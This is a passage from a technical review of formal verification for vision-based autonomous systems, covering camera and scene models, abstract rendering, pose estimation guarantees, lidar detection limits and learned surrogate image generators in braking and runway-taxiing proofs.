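Sometimes careful annotators disagree because the question has no single right answer. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to distinguish a pedestrian from a rider. Under a common definition, people who walk or stand are pedestrians, so someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. A cyclist sitting on the saddle while waiting at a traffic light is harder to classify. Under many labelling guides, anyone with a foot on the ground is a pedestrian, but often the foot isn't visible. The guide then needs another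 rule, and annotators can remember only so many.

Other projects use different definitions. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, counts cyclists and skaters as targets along with people on foot. The same network could be proved correct under one of these definitions and wrong under the other.

It therefore makes sense to derive λ from how the vehicle will use the answer. In the Uber crash, the class mattered because the software used it to predict where the woman would go. If a planner treats pedestrians and riders identically, λ can merge them. If it treats them differently, requiring the one true class when the foot is hidden would make the proof impossible. λ can accept either class in those cases, but then the planner has to be safe with both.

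Leaving out difficult cases can exclude people the system needs to detect. When Schwirten and colleagues removed highly ambiguous examples from a pedestrian detector's training data, the detector raised fewer false alarms but also found slightly fewer pedestrians, especially partly hidden ones, because a large share of the ambiguous examples were people behind other objects. Removing the same cases from a specification would make the proof easier, but the proof would then not cover people who step out from behind parked cars.

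Whether a numerical answer is accurate enough also depends on the task. Suppose a car can brake at 7 metres per second squared and brakes at the last possible moment. At 8 metres a second, it needs 4.6 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 5 metres away and the network estimates 6, the car brakes one metre too late and hits it at about 3.7 metres a second. At 30 metres a second, the car needs 64 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the same one-metre error does no immediate harm because the car has more than a second to take new readings before it must brake. An error that persists until then would cause the same collision.

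A single limit Δ for all distances is therefore either too strict far away or too loose nearby. The specification can instead use a limit that varies with the state:

f(x) − λ(s) ≤ Δ(s)

Here Δ(s) depends on the distance and the car's speed. The formula limits only overestimates because underestimates, which make the car brake early, need a separate and perhaps looser limit. Tiler could check such a requirement, since it already computes separate bounds for each tile. The reference data would have to be most accurate at short range, but *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* found that nearby objects were just as prone to annotation errors as distant ones.

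## How faithful are hand-built models of the camera and scene?

In a hand-built model, people write the formulas that turn a world state into an image, rather than having a network learn them. The models in published proofs describe the geometry of a scene fairly well, but they leave out nearly everything that light, weather and dirt do to a picture. Tiler's road camera is one of the simplest. Later researchers have modelled runways, triangle meshes and scenes reconstructed from photographs.

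### From a scene point to a pixel

Nearly all of these models use a pinhole camera, in which light travels in a straight line from a scene point through a tiny hole to the sensor. Suppose the point is X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres above or below it and Z metres in front. It then appears at the pixel

u = fX/Z + w/2,  v = fY/Z + h/2

where w and h are the image's width and height and f is the focal length, all in pixels. If the camera moves or turns, X, Y and Z change, and the model calculates them by rotating and shifting the point's coordinates.

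The camera in two of the studies below has a focal length of about 533 pixels. A point 10 centimetres to the side appears 53 pixels from the middle of the image when it is one metre away, and 36 pixels from the middle when it is 1.5 metres away.

A proof has to cover a range of positions. If the distance is from 1 to 1.5 metres and the sideways offset is from 10 to 12 centimetres, the point must appear between 533 × 0.10 / 1.5 = 36 and 533 × 0.12 / 1 = 64 pixels from the middle. Repeating the calculation for each corner of a flat, convex object gives a patch of pixels where that corner could appear. The object's image must then lie within the smallest convex shape that contains all the patches.

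Rotation introduces sines and cosines, which a verifier can enclose between parallel lines. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, give an example in which the sine of any angle x from 30° to 90° lies within 0.0602 of 0.4851x + 0.2981 (with x in radians). They enclose the cosine in the same way and keep both expressions tied to the same x. This stops later steps from combining the sine of 30° with the cosine of 90°, which would loosen the bounds.

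### A camera written as a neural network

NNLander-VeriF, a method for verifying aircraft landing systems, rewrites the pinhole camera as a neural network and attaches it to the front of the network that lands the aircraft. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing verifiers can then analyse the combined network. Its input is the aircraft's state, a few numbers, instead of an image with thousands of pixels.

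Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, show how network layers can draw a shape. To decide whether a pixel lies inside a convex polygon, their model calculates a number Cᵢ for each edge, whose sign shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which is the case exactly when

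|C₁| + … + |Cₙ| = |C₁ + … + Cₙ|.

Two ReLUs can produce each absolute value, since |z| = max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0). These layers need no training, because the camera's settings and the shape's dimensions determine every weight. But for a 640 × 480 image of runway markings with 76 edges, one layer has 47 million units.

NNLander-VeriF covers changes in the aircraft's position and angle, but Mitra and colleagues note that its camera model is specific to one environment. A different runway requires a new model.

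### Positions that produce the same image

Habeeb, Prabhakar and colleagues modeled the camera and the scene separately. Their scene is a list of triangles from a 3D design program, and a general formula gives the image a pinhole camera would produce from any position.

Since an image has a finite number of pixels, a camera can often move slightly without changing the image. An image-invariant region is a set of positions that all produce the same image. The verifier splits the possible positions into these regions and runs the controller once on each region's image. This avoids the looseness of Tiler's boxes, which contain images that no position produces.

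A network cannot tell apart positions in the same region, so if a region is ten centimetres wide, no network can be proved to keep its position error below five centimetres.

The drawback is that there can be as many regions as there are different images the camera could produce. Mitra and colleagues report that the largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. The group's later method scales to much larger problems. It uses interval images, which give each pixel a range of colours over a set of positions. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstract Rendering* that the method works out the colours and depths each triangle could contribute to each pixel, then merges the results by depth. It lets the camera move but not turn, which is a serious limitation for a car or an aircraft.

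### Objects that move separately

In the proofs discussed so far, the camera moves through a fixed scene. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* instead divides the picture into layers that can move independently. One test system, Acrobot, is a swinging arm with two links. The first link's layer rotates with its joint, while the second link's layer rotates by its own angle and also moves with the end of the first link.

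Each layer i has colours Yᵢ and a mask αᵢ, which is 1 where the layer is opaque and 0 where it is transparent. With a background Y₀ and two layers, each pixel is

α₂Y₂ + (1 − α₂)[α₁Y₁ + (1 − α₁)Y₀].

The method bounds every colour and mask value by linear functions of the movement, combines them with this formula, and passes the result to the controller. On three standard control problems, bounding a 100 × 100 image took 4 to 26 seconds per time step. The bounds on the system's future states were useful for several steps before becoming too wide.

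The method's definitions also allow changes in brightness and contrast, which replace a pixel value p with ψp + φ, but the experiments vary only the geometry. The order of the layers is also fixed, whereas in a three-dimensional scene, which object is in front depends on where the camera is.

### Abstract rendering

Li and colleagues address this problem for Gaussian splat scenes, which are much more realistic. Such a scene consists of up to hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured blobs (splats), each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. Software can fit the splats to ordinary photographs of a place.

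To find a pixel's colour, the renderer first converts every splat from world coordinates to camera coordinates and then projects it onto the image. Next, it calculates each splat's effective opacity at the pixel, which falls as the pixel gets further from the splat's centre. Finally, it blends the colours, with nearer splats partly hiding those behind them:

colour = Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ · [splat j is in front of splat i])

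Here cᵢ is a splat's colour, aᵢ is its effective opacity, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

Abstract rendering carries out the rendering steps for a whole range of camera positions and angles at once. It replaces each operation with linear upper and lower bounds, and produces a darkest and a brightest possible value for each pixel's red, green and blue.

The blending step causes trouble because the order of the splats may change as the camera moves. Suppose a red splat and a blue one both have an effective opacity of 0.6, and either could be in front. The red splat contributes 0.6 to the pixel's red value if it is in front and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if it is behind.

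An ordinary renderer sorts the splats by depth. When the order is uncertain, either splat could be first or second. A verifier that bounds the two positions separately can count the red splat twice, which gives an upper bound of 0.84, or not at all, which gives a lower bound of 0. The formula above avoids this by comparing splats in pairs, so it counts each one once. In this example it gives the true range, 0.24 to 0.6.

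In Li and colleagues' example with three splats, sorting gave an upper bound of 0.653 for the red value of one pixel. Comparing pairs gave a bound of 0.575, and the highest value they found by sampling camera positions was 0.574.

The bounds are still somewhat loose even with this formula. In the example with two splats, the blue value also ranges from 0.24 to 0.6, and the bounds allow both colours to be 0.6 at once, although only one splat can be in front. With thousands of splats, the formula multiplies many uncertain numbers, which Li and colleagues identify as the main source of looseness.

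The table below shows some of their results. The gap is the distance between a pixel's upper and lower colour bounds. It is 0 if the colour is known exactly and 1.73 if the pixel could be anything from black to white. The movements are measured in each scene's own units.

| Scene | Splats | Camera movement | Time | Mean gap, proved | Mean gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.1 in position | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
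| Airport | 878,217 | 0.5 in position | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport, another view | 878,217 | 0.06° about one axis | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 0.05 in one direction | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 0.002 in position | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The method handles impressively large scenes, but most of the bounds are too loose to be of much use. In the garden, the average pixel's gap is nearly two-thirds of the maximum, so a verifier would have to prove that a network works on a huge variety of images the camera could never take. Random sampling misses some extreme views, so the true gap is somewhat larger than the sampled one, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

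Splitting the camera's range into smaller pieces reduces the gap but takes longer. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

Compared with interval images, abstract rendering is faster and allows rotation, but its bounds loosen more quickly as the range of movement grows. On one mesh scene converted to splats, both methods had a mean gap of 0.11, but abstract rendering took 105 seconds and interval images took 26 minutes. When the range of movement tripled, the gap rose to 0.32 for abstract rendering and 0.14 for interval images.

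Long, thin splats make the bounds much worse. The renderer computes a splat's effective opacity by inverting a matrix that describes its shape, and for a thin splat, a tiny uncertainty in the matrix becomes a large one in the inverse. In one case, a matrix entry known to within about 1% (0.316 to 0.320) led to an entry in the inverse between 38 and 52. Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty for thin splats, and the bounds became much tighter. This fix is reasonable, but it changes the observation process g to make the proof easier, so someone should check that the new scene still matches the real place.

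Li and colleagues confirmed that sampled renderings stayed within the bounds, which tests their software against the renderer, but they did not compare the bounds with new photographs for any scene. The garden and the stump are real places, so their splats presumably reproduce the lighting at the time of the original photographs. The method can also vary the splats. In one test, the trees' red values varied by up to 0.5, and in another the trees moved by a metre. An engineer could use colour ranges like these to represent changing light, but only crudely, because real shadows move.

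### Estimating position from a known shape

Runway markings and road signs have standard shapes, which makes the scene much easier to model. Methods in two 2026 papers use such shapes to estimate a camera's pose (its position and orientation) with a guarantee. Both methods work with black-and-white images and were tested with an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness.

Ladner and colleagues estimate the pose without a neural network. Before the system is in use, their program divides the possible poses into boxes and calculates which pixels the target could light up from each box. When a real image arrives, the program discards the boxes whose poses could not have produced it. It then uses the target's corners to rule out more poses in the remaining boxes. If the assumptions hold, the poses that are left must include the true one.

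In 100 simulated landing images for each target, the set always contained the true pose. When the target was the runway number 30, the set averaged 0.16% of the volume of all possible poses. A pose consists of six numbers, so if the method narrowed all six equally, each would still have about a third of its original range (0.342⁶ ≈ 0.0016).

The real-world test used 138 images of a slow-vehicle sign, with a motion-capture system measuring the true poses. The set contained the true pose every time. It took up 5.5% of the volume for raw images and 1.2% after basic noise removal. By the same calculation, a sideways position that could initially be anywhere within one metre would still be uncertain by about 62 centimetres for raw images and 48 centimetres after noise removal. Each raw image took 3.4 seconds to process, though the program is written in MATLAB and could probably be made much faster.

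The guarantee assumes that the whole target is visible and that nothing else is in the picture. It also assumes that noise affects at most 1% of the pixels, a limit the researchers set empirically, and never switches off a pixel on the target's edge. Mud on a corner of the sign could break this last assumption, and the program might then discard the true pose. The 138 successes are encouraging, but a sample of that size would have a 25% chance of showing no failures even if the assumptions failed for 1% of images at random.

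Santa Cruz and colleagues train a neural network on images from their hand-built camera model. They then test it on a grid of poses and add a margin for the poses in between. Their bound is

error ≤ ε + (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1).

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the camera model and the network.

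For the sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses, and the bound was 434 millimetres and 21.8°. This bound is weak for a sign at most 1.5 metres away, although the median error in a separate test was only 57 millimetres. Conventional geometric methods were usually more accurate than the network. The best had a median error of 3.7 millimetres, but it returned no usable estimate for 16% of the poses, and its angle error reached 66°. The new network always returned an estimate, and its angle error never exceeded 11.5°.

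The margin may not be valid. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ to 1, but an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel in a black-and-white image, so no finite L₁ can hold for every pair of poses.

The value given for L₂, 0.1651, also looks too low. Two 640 × 480 black-and-white images differ by at most √307,200 ≈ 554, so with this value the network's position estimates could differ by at most 0.1651 × 554 ≈ 92 millimetres. But the network correctly tracks signs over a range of about a metre. The constant may be in different units from the rest of the formula. Until someone resolves this, the 434 millimetres is better treated as an estimate based on a very thorough test than as a proved bound.

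The same paper has the most direct comparison between a hand-built model and a real camera. Santa Cruz and colleagues compared generated images of the sign with real ones from the same poses, and reported that the sign's corners in the generated images were off by at most about three pixels at full resolution. At a distance of one metre, an error of that size is equivalent to moving the camera by about 6 millimetres. It could also change around a thousand pixels along the sign's outline, so the noise limit has to allow for those changes.

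They also recorded 1,320 real frames of runway markings surrounded by other objects, and showed results for 12 of them. Filters remove everything outside the area where the markings could appear, but the guarantee holds only if any clutter left inside this area stays below the noise limit.

### Lidar and the gaps between its beams

A lidar measures distances directly, so a model of it can ignore colour and most changes in lighting. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues analyse an existing obstacle detector that uses programmed geometric rules instead of a neural network. They prove strict limits on what it can detect and support the analysis with real sensor data. Engineers can use such limits to work out what kind of lidar a given safety standard requires.

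A simplified calculation shows why such limits exist. If neighbouring beams are separated by a small vertical angle γ (in radians), they are about dγ apart at distance d. An upright obstacle of height H is certain to be hit by at least k beams if

H ≥ kdγ.

A detector that has beams 0.4° apart and requires two hits is certain to find a half-metre obstacle up to about 36 metres away. Beyond that, detection depends on where the beams fall. This calculation assumes that every beam that hits the obstacle returns a reading, but very dark or mirror-like surfaces can prevent this.

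### Effects the models leave out

| Method | What can vary | Noise | Comparison with a real sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera as a network | Aircraft position and angle | None | None reported |
| Image-invariant regions | Camera position | None | None reported |
| Interval images | Camera position | None | None reported |
| Separately moving layers | Position and angle of each object | None | None |
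| Abstract rendering | Camera pose; colour, position and opacity of splats | None | None |
| Pose from boxes | Camera pose | Limited number of wrong pixels | 138 images |
| Pose from a trained network | Camera pose | Limited number of wrong pixels, including clutter | Corner positions; 1,320 frames |
| Rule-based lidar detection | Obstacle size and distance | Not in the simplified formula | Real lidar data |

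None of the camera models directly represents rain, fog, glare, lens dirt, motion blur or exposure. The limits on wrong pixels can account for a few specks of dirt, but Santa Cruz and colleagues explicitly exclude large objects in front of the target and changes in lighting across the whole image.

Motion blur could be a particular problem for their method, which averages ten frames to get a clean image. Each frame collects a tenth of a second of data, so if the frames don't overlap, each averaged image covers a full second. In that time, a car travelling at 10 metres a second would move 10 metres.

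Some of these effects would be fairly easy to add. A uniform change in brightness and contrast needs only the two variables ψ and φ, though each variable would multiply the computation required by a method like Tiler. Rain on a lens has no comparably simple formula. Mitra and colleagues suggest that future models include uncertainty about the environment and the camera, possibly as probabilities.

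Unknown objects are even harder to model, because a mesh or splat scene contains only what someone put into it or photographed. A specification could allow for an extra object of any shape and colour, but such an object could completely hide the runway or the sign, and then no estimator could meet the specification.

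## Can a learned image model stand in for the camera?

A neural network can learn from examples what a camera's images look like, even though nobody has a formula for every way that light and weather can change a picture of a road. An image generator trained this way is called a surrogate when it replaces the real camera in a proof. Surrogates have let researchers verify systems whose surroundings would be very hard to model by hand. The guarantees cover every image the generator can produce, but nobody has proved that it can produce every image a real camera could.

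### Joining a generator to the perception network

A generator G takes a world state s and a few extra numbers z, called latent variables, and returns an image. The state might be the distance to a stopped car. The latent variables account for differences between images of the same state, such as the lighting. If z can take any value in a box Z, the observation process is

g(s) = { G(s, z) : z ∈ Z }.

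An engineer can feed the generator's output straight into the perception network f, which turns the pair into a single network from s and z to an estimate. The verifier then divides the state space into cells and tries to prove, for each cell, that

|f(G(s, z)) − λ(s)| ≤ Δ for every s in the cell and every z ∈ Z.

NNLander-VeriF attaches its geometric camera model in the same way, but a surrogate learns its weights from images.

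Ideally, a network would have to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead, but as Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, nobody can define that set mathematically. They instead require the network to recognise every image that one particular generator can produce for a car at that distance. This requirement is precise enough to prove, but it concerns a different set of images.

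### The first surrogates

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) built an early version of such a model for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They trained a generator on 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels and labelled with the car's distance and angle. They then divided part of the state space into 400 cells and used a solver to check whether the estimate in each was always within 25 centimetres of the truth. The solver proved this for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and gave no answer for 126. The run took 208 hours.

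In another experiment, they cut a gap of varying width into the lane marker and trained a latent variable to represent this damage. They had to restrict the training so that changing this variable did not also change the apparent distance or angle. Otherwise, G(s, z) could have shown a different distance or angle from the one in s, and λ(s) would have been the wrong answer for that image.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a closed loop. The system steers an aircraft along a runway at 5 metres a second. A network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The training data were 10,000 images of 8 × 16 pixels from the flight simulator X-Plane, all taken on the same 200-metre stretch of one runway. Two latent variables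 were meant to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which affects whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

The generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while another, the discriminator, learns to separate them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Most verifiers could not handle this generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to copy it.

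The proof, which used 16,384 cells, shows that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centreline and 10° of the right heading will reach a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. This holds for every image the generator can produce, in any order.

### How much of the real image set does the generator cover?

Since the guarantee does not cover real images that the generator can't produce, Katz and colleagues measured recall, the share of known images that the generator can closely reproduce. For each training image oᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, they calculated the distance to the nearest generated image:

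dᵢ = the minimum of ‖G(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖ over all z ∈ Z.

Recall at a chosen distance r is the share of images with dᵢ ≤ r. A distance of 1 could mean that a single pixel changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels changed by about 9% of the brightness scale. Katz and colleagues found the minimum with a verification tool rather than relying on random values of z.

The measure revealed that one candidate generator suffered from mode collapse, a common fault in which a GAN produces only a narrow selection of images. This generator drew the runway between the centreline's dashes but left out the dashes. The chosen generator had much smaller distances, and its worst image showed the runway's edge at a slightly wrong angle.

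Katz and colleagues also used recall to check a more questionable decision, which was to cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8. They made the cut because their first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed images when z was near the edge of its range. The smaller range can exclude realistic images along with the flawed ones. Recall was the right thing to check, and it did not fall much, but it was measured only on images they already had.

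The measure's main weakness is that it used only the training images, which all came from one runway. Even a perfect score on new images would leave some doubt. If 10,000 independent images from the conditions of use all lay within r of a generated image, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one image in 3,300 would lie farther away. The taxiing controller uses one image a second, so it could still meet one such image every 55 minutes. For the images within r, the verification would also have to allow for that distance, for example by widening each pixel's range.

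### Conditions for a learned set of changes

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose more general conditions. Their generator alters an existing photograph x instead of drawing one from a state. It learns from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same room under a different lamp. The perturbation set S(x) contains every image the generator can make from x with latent variables no larger than a limit ε. They want such a set to have two properties:

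- **Necessary subset.** For an observed pair, S(x) contains an image within a distance δ of x̃.
- **Sufficient likelihood.** If z is random, the generator gives x̃ at least a certain average probability density.

A worst-case proof needs the necessary subset property, because that property limits how far an observed change can lie outside the set. Sufficient likelihood matters more for producing realistic training images.

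Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder can satisfy both. This network learns to compress the difference between two images into a few numbers and rebuild the changed image from them. The δ and ε they can guarantee depend on how well the training has worked for each pair of images.

One experiment used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. The average approximation error on test images was 0.006. The researchers chose ε large enough to include the encodings of all the changes in a validation set, because a set of allowed changes that is too large is usually better than one that is too small.

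S(x) may still omit lighting conditions that can occur, because the necessary subset property covers only observed pairs and allows an error of δ even for those. A generator trained only on scenes lit by lamps could satisfy the property perfectly and still be unable to produce the glare of a low sun.

### The braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues moved from runways to a harder test, in which a car must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance to the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres a second. A 100 × 100 grid divides these ranges into cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres a second. The generator produces a small grayscale image from the distance and four latent variables, each limited to ±0.01. The controller sets the braking force 20 times a second. A cell counts as safe if a car starting there always stops in time.

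Their simplest method could not prove any cell safe. In the furthest and slowest cell, the car is at least 59.4 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres a second. It travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but that can take it across the boundary into the next cell. The method then treats all of that cell as reachable, which also discards how much the car has slowed. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the car would stop within about three centimetres.

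Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several copies of the generator, the controller and the car's dynamics into one larger network, so that the rounding happens less often. They verified 384 cells with two steps at a time and 2,669 with three. Collisions occurred in simulations of another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. More steps would have made the network too slow to analyse.

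Making the controller act less often also made it much easier to verify. At 5 decisions a second instead of 20, only 3.5% of the cells remained undecided. But the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 4.4%, so the slower controller was slightly worse. The share of decided cells is therefore a poor way to choose between controllers.

The range of ±0.01 has no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which lighting or kinds of car it covers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that larger ranges and more latent variables would require faster verification methods.

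### One image for each state

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose removing the latent variables. (This is not the Geng who studied patterns of neuron activity.) They argue that because the variables have no physical meaning, researchers have to choose wide ranges for them, and the generator then produces far more variety than the camera. Their surrogate is a deterministic world model, a network that returns exactly one image for each state.

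The image model is trained to be most accurate where accuracy affects the controller. A program covers each patch of a training image in turn and records how much the controller's action changes. The training then gives more weight to the pixels that affect the action most. It also penalises any difference between the controller's action on the generated image and its action on the original.

Geng and colleagues compared this surrogate with a GAN on a braking system and three standard control problems. The surrogate's mean squared image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the GAN's, and the verifier's intervals for how well each system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

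Part of that improvement comes from proving less, because a model with one image per state leaves out variation in lighting, weather and the other car's appearance. Some of the GAN's variety was meaningless noise, so it was reasonable to remove that, but with all variation removed, the proof doesn't cover any condition missing from the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may fail under large changes in lighting.

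The experiments also show that accurate images don't guarantee accurate trajectories. In MountainCar, where a simulated car has to climb a hill, the world model without the penalty on the controller's actions had a mean squared image error of 0.0023, against 0.0480 for the GAN. Yet its simulated trajectories deviated from the true ones by 3.05% of the state range, hardly better than the GAN's 3.52%. Adding the penalty reduced the deviation to 0.07%, even though the image error rose slightly to 0.0029.

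The penalty ties the surrogate to one controller. Geng and colleagues found that when the penalty was too strong, the surrogate fitted the controller instead of the camera. An engineer who retrains the controller should check the surrogate again, because the new controller may respond to details that did not affect the old one.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* keeps the latent variables but gives them a physical meaning. In its colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. The proof therefore covers a range of conditions that a person can understand, to the extent that the model renders them correctly.

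The state determines the layout of the image, and the sun's altitude z then adjusts its appearance. For each channel of the network's last internal layer, and again for each colour of the image, the model replaces a value h with

(1 + γ(z))h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. These operations are easy for a verifier to bound. They probably suit overall brightness and colour better than shadows that lengthen as the sun sinks.

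The researchers recorded 240 drives in the simulator CARLA, each with a fixed sun altitude, and held back 50 for testing. The model has only 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. Unlike Geng and colleagues, the researchers did not tune it to the controller.

Their verification procedure combines several methods:

1. **Falsification** simulates thousands of runs from each cell. If one ends in a confirmed collision, the whole cell counts as falsified, even if parts of it are safe.
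2. **Forward analysis** bounds the images, actions and next states, step by step, for the remaining cells.
3. **Adaptive refinement** tightens the bounds and splits undecided cells into smaller ones.
4. **Symbolic analysis** treats several steps together, as Cai and colleagues did, so that less error accumulates between them.
5. **Backward analysis** starts from the collision and calculates which states could lead to it. If the forward analysis shows that the car is not in any of these states at some intermediate step, the cell is safe.

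The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells each method decided. The grayscale GAN is the generator that Cai and colleagues released.

| | Grayscale GAN, Cai and colleagues' method | Grayscale GAN, new procedure | Colour world model, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| by forward analysis | – | 2,208 | 305 |
| by refinement | – | 551 | 156 |
| by symbolic analysis | – | 3 | 0 |
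| by backward analysis | – | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Unresolved | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| Graphics processor hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

The new procedure decided every cell of the grayscale benchmark, a big advance on the earlier result. Of the 1,825 unresolved colour cells, the procedure had tried and failed on only three. The rest were unresolved because the computation was unfinished, and the researchers estimate that finishing it would bring the total to about 3,600 hours.

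Most of the falsified cells don't reveal a fault in the perception network, because no controller could have stopped the car in time. Under full braking, the simulated car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres a second. By that calculation, a crash is unavoidable from a little under a third of the state space, and the procedure falsified about 35% of the cells.

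The model also lets the latent variable change freely at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to directly overhead within a twentieth of a second. This strengthens the guarantee for the verified cells, but a simulated collision that depends on such a jump could not happen on a real road.

To make the colour proof practical, the researchers replaced the benchmark's original attention-based perception network with a smaller convolutional one. In a separate comparison limited to 10 hours of computing, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The convolutional network was easier to verify but less accurate, with an average distance error of 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the attention network.

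### A complete proof about an inaccurate image

The researchers also compared each surrogate's images with simulated frames not used to train their own models. Structural similarity compares small windows of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. Pixel error is the root mean square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
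|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Small world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Medium world model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | Large world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
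| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The complete proof applies to the surrogate with the lowest similarity in the table, 0.449. That generator roughly matches the scene's average brightness but loses the scene's structure. The colour world model scored 0.823, but its proof is still incomplete.

Completeness, the share of cells that the verifier can decide for a given surrogate, is therefore separate from fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the camera. Improving the verifier does not improve fidelity. For example, a generator that returned the same grey rectangle for every state would be very easy to analyse, but a complete proof about it would be useless.

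The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the GANs. The world model received the true sun altitude for each colour frame, whereas the researchers fixed the GANs' latent variables at the middle of their range. Cai and colleagues' training images are unpublished, and their generator may have learned a scene that differs from the new test frames. Its score of 0.449 shows that it matches these frames badly, but it may match its own training scene better. Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Serrano and colleagues also reported 0.823, but for tiny black-and-white images that their generator had trained on.

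### Why a low average error is not enough

A worst-case guarantee for the real camera requires a limit on how much any of its images can differ from the generated ones. The scores above are averages over pixels and frames, so a large error in one place may barely change them.

If a 32 × 32 image is perfect except for a 4 × 4 patch that is black where it should be white, its pixel error is 0.125. This is close to the colour world model's average of 0.118, yet the patch could contain an entire distant car. Averaging over frames can hide even larger errors. If one of the 2,487 test frames were wrong by the maximum amount at every pixel, the overall error would rise only to about 0.120.

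Wong and Kolter give a mathematical example of the same problem. Their error function is zero everywhere except for a triangular spike of height a, which extends 1/a² to either side of its centre. The area under the spike is 1/a, so as a grows, the average error shrinks towards zero while the maximum grows without limit. At a = 100, the average under a standard normal distribution is about 0.004 and the maximum is 100. They use this example to explain why training may leave some generated images far from any real change. The example also applies to a surrogate that is accurate in nearly every state and badly wrong in a few.

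Dean and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly the error can change. Such a limit would rule out these spikes, but it would have to hold for the camera too.

### From the simulator to a real camera

All the vehicle surrogates described above were trained on simulated frames. Training one requires thousands of images, each labelled with the vehicle's exact state, including dangerous states such as high speed close to an obstacle. A simulator supplies these cheaply and safely. Mitra and colleagues point out that labelled real-world data are expensive to collect, but that a simulation may not reflect the conditions in which the system will operate.

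Two gaps therefore separate the proof from real driving, one between the surrogate and the simulator and one between the simulator and a real camera. In the worst case, they add up. The published fidelity scores measure only the first gap, so even a surrogate that matched the CARLA simulator perfectly could be wrong about a wet street in winter. The "real camera" that Geng and colleagues compare their model with is itself simulated.

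Mitra and colleagues describe an approach that adds noise learned from real measurements to an idealised model of the surroundings. It treats ordinary effects, such as blur, separately from disruptive ones, such as reflected lidar beams. The guarantee still depends on how accurate the noise model is, and the approach's developers plan to add a statistical bound on that model's error.

Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Geng and colleagues leave the transfer to a real system for future work and suggest a statistical bound on how far the trajectories of the real and surrogate systems can diverge. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* acknowledges that no formal guarantee relates its surrogate to the camera it replaces, and proposes training on real camera images next. It also does not claim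 that its bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes them.

### What a surrogate is good for

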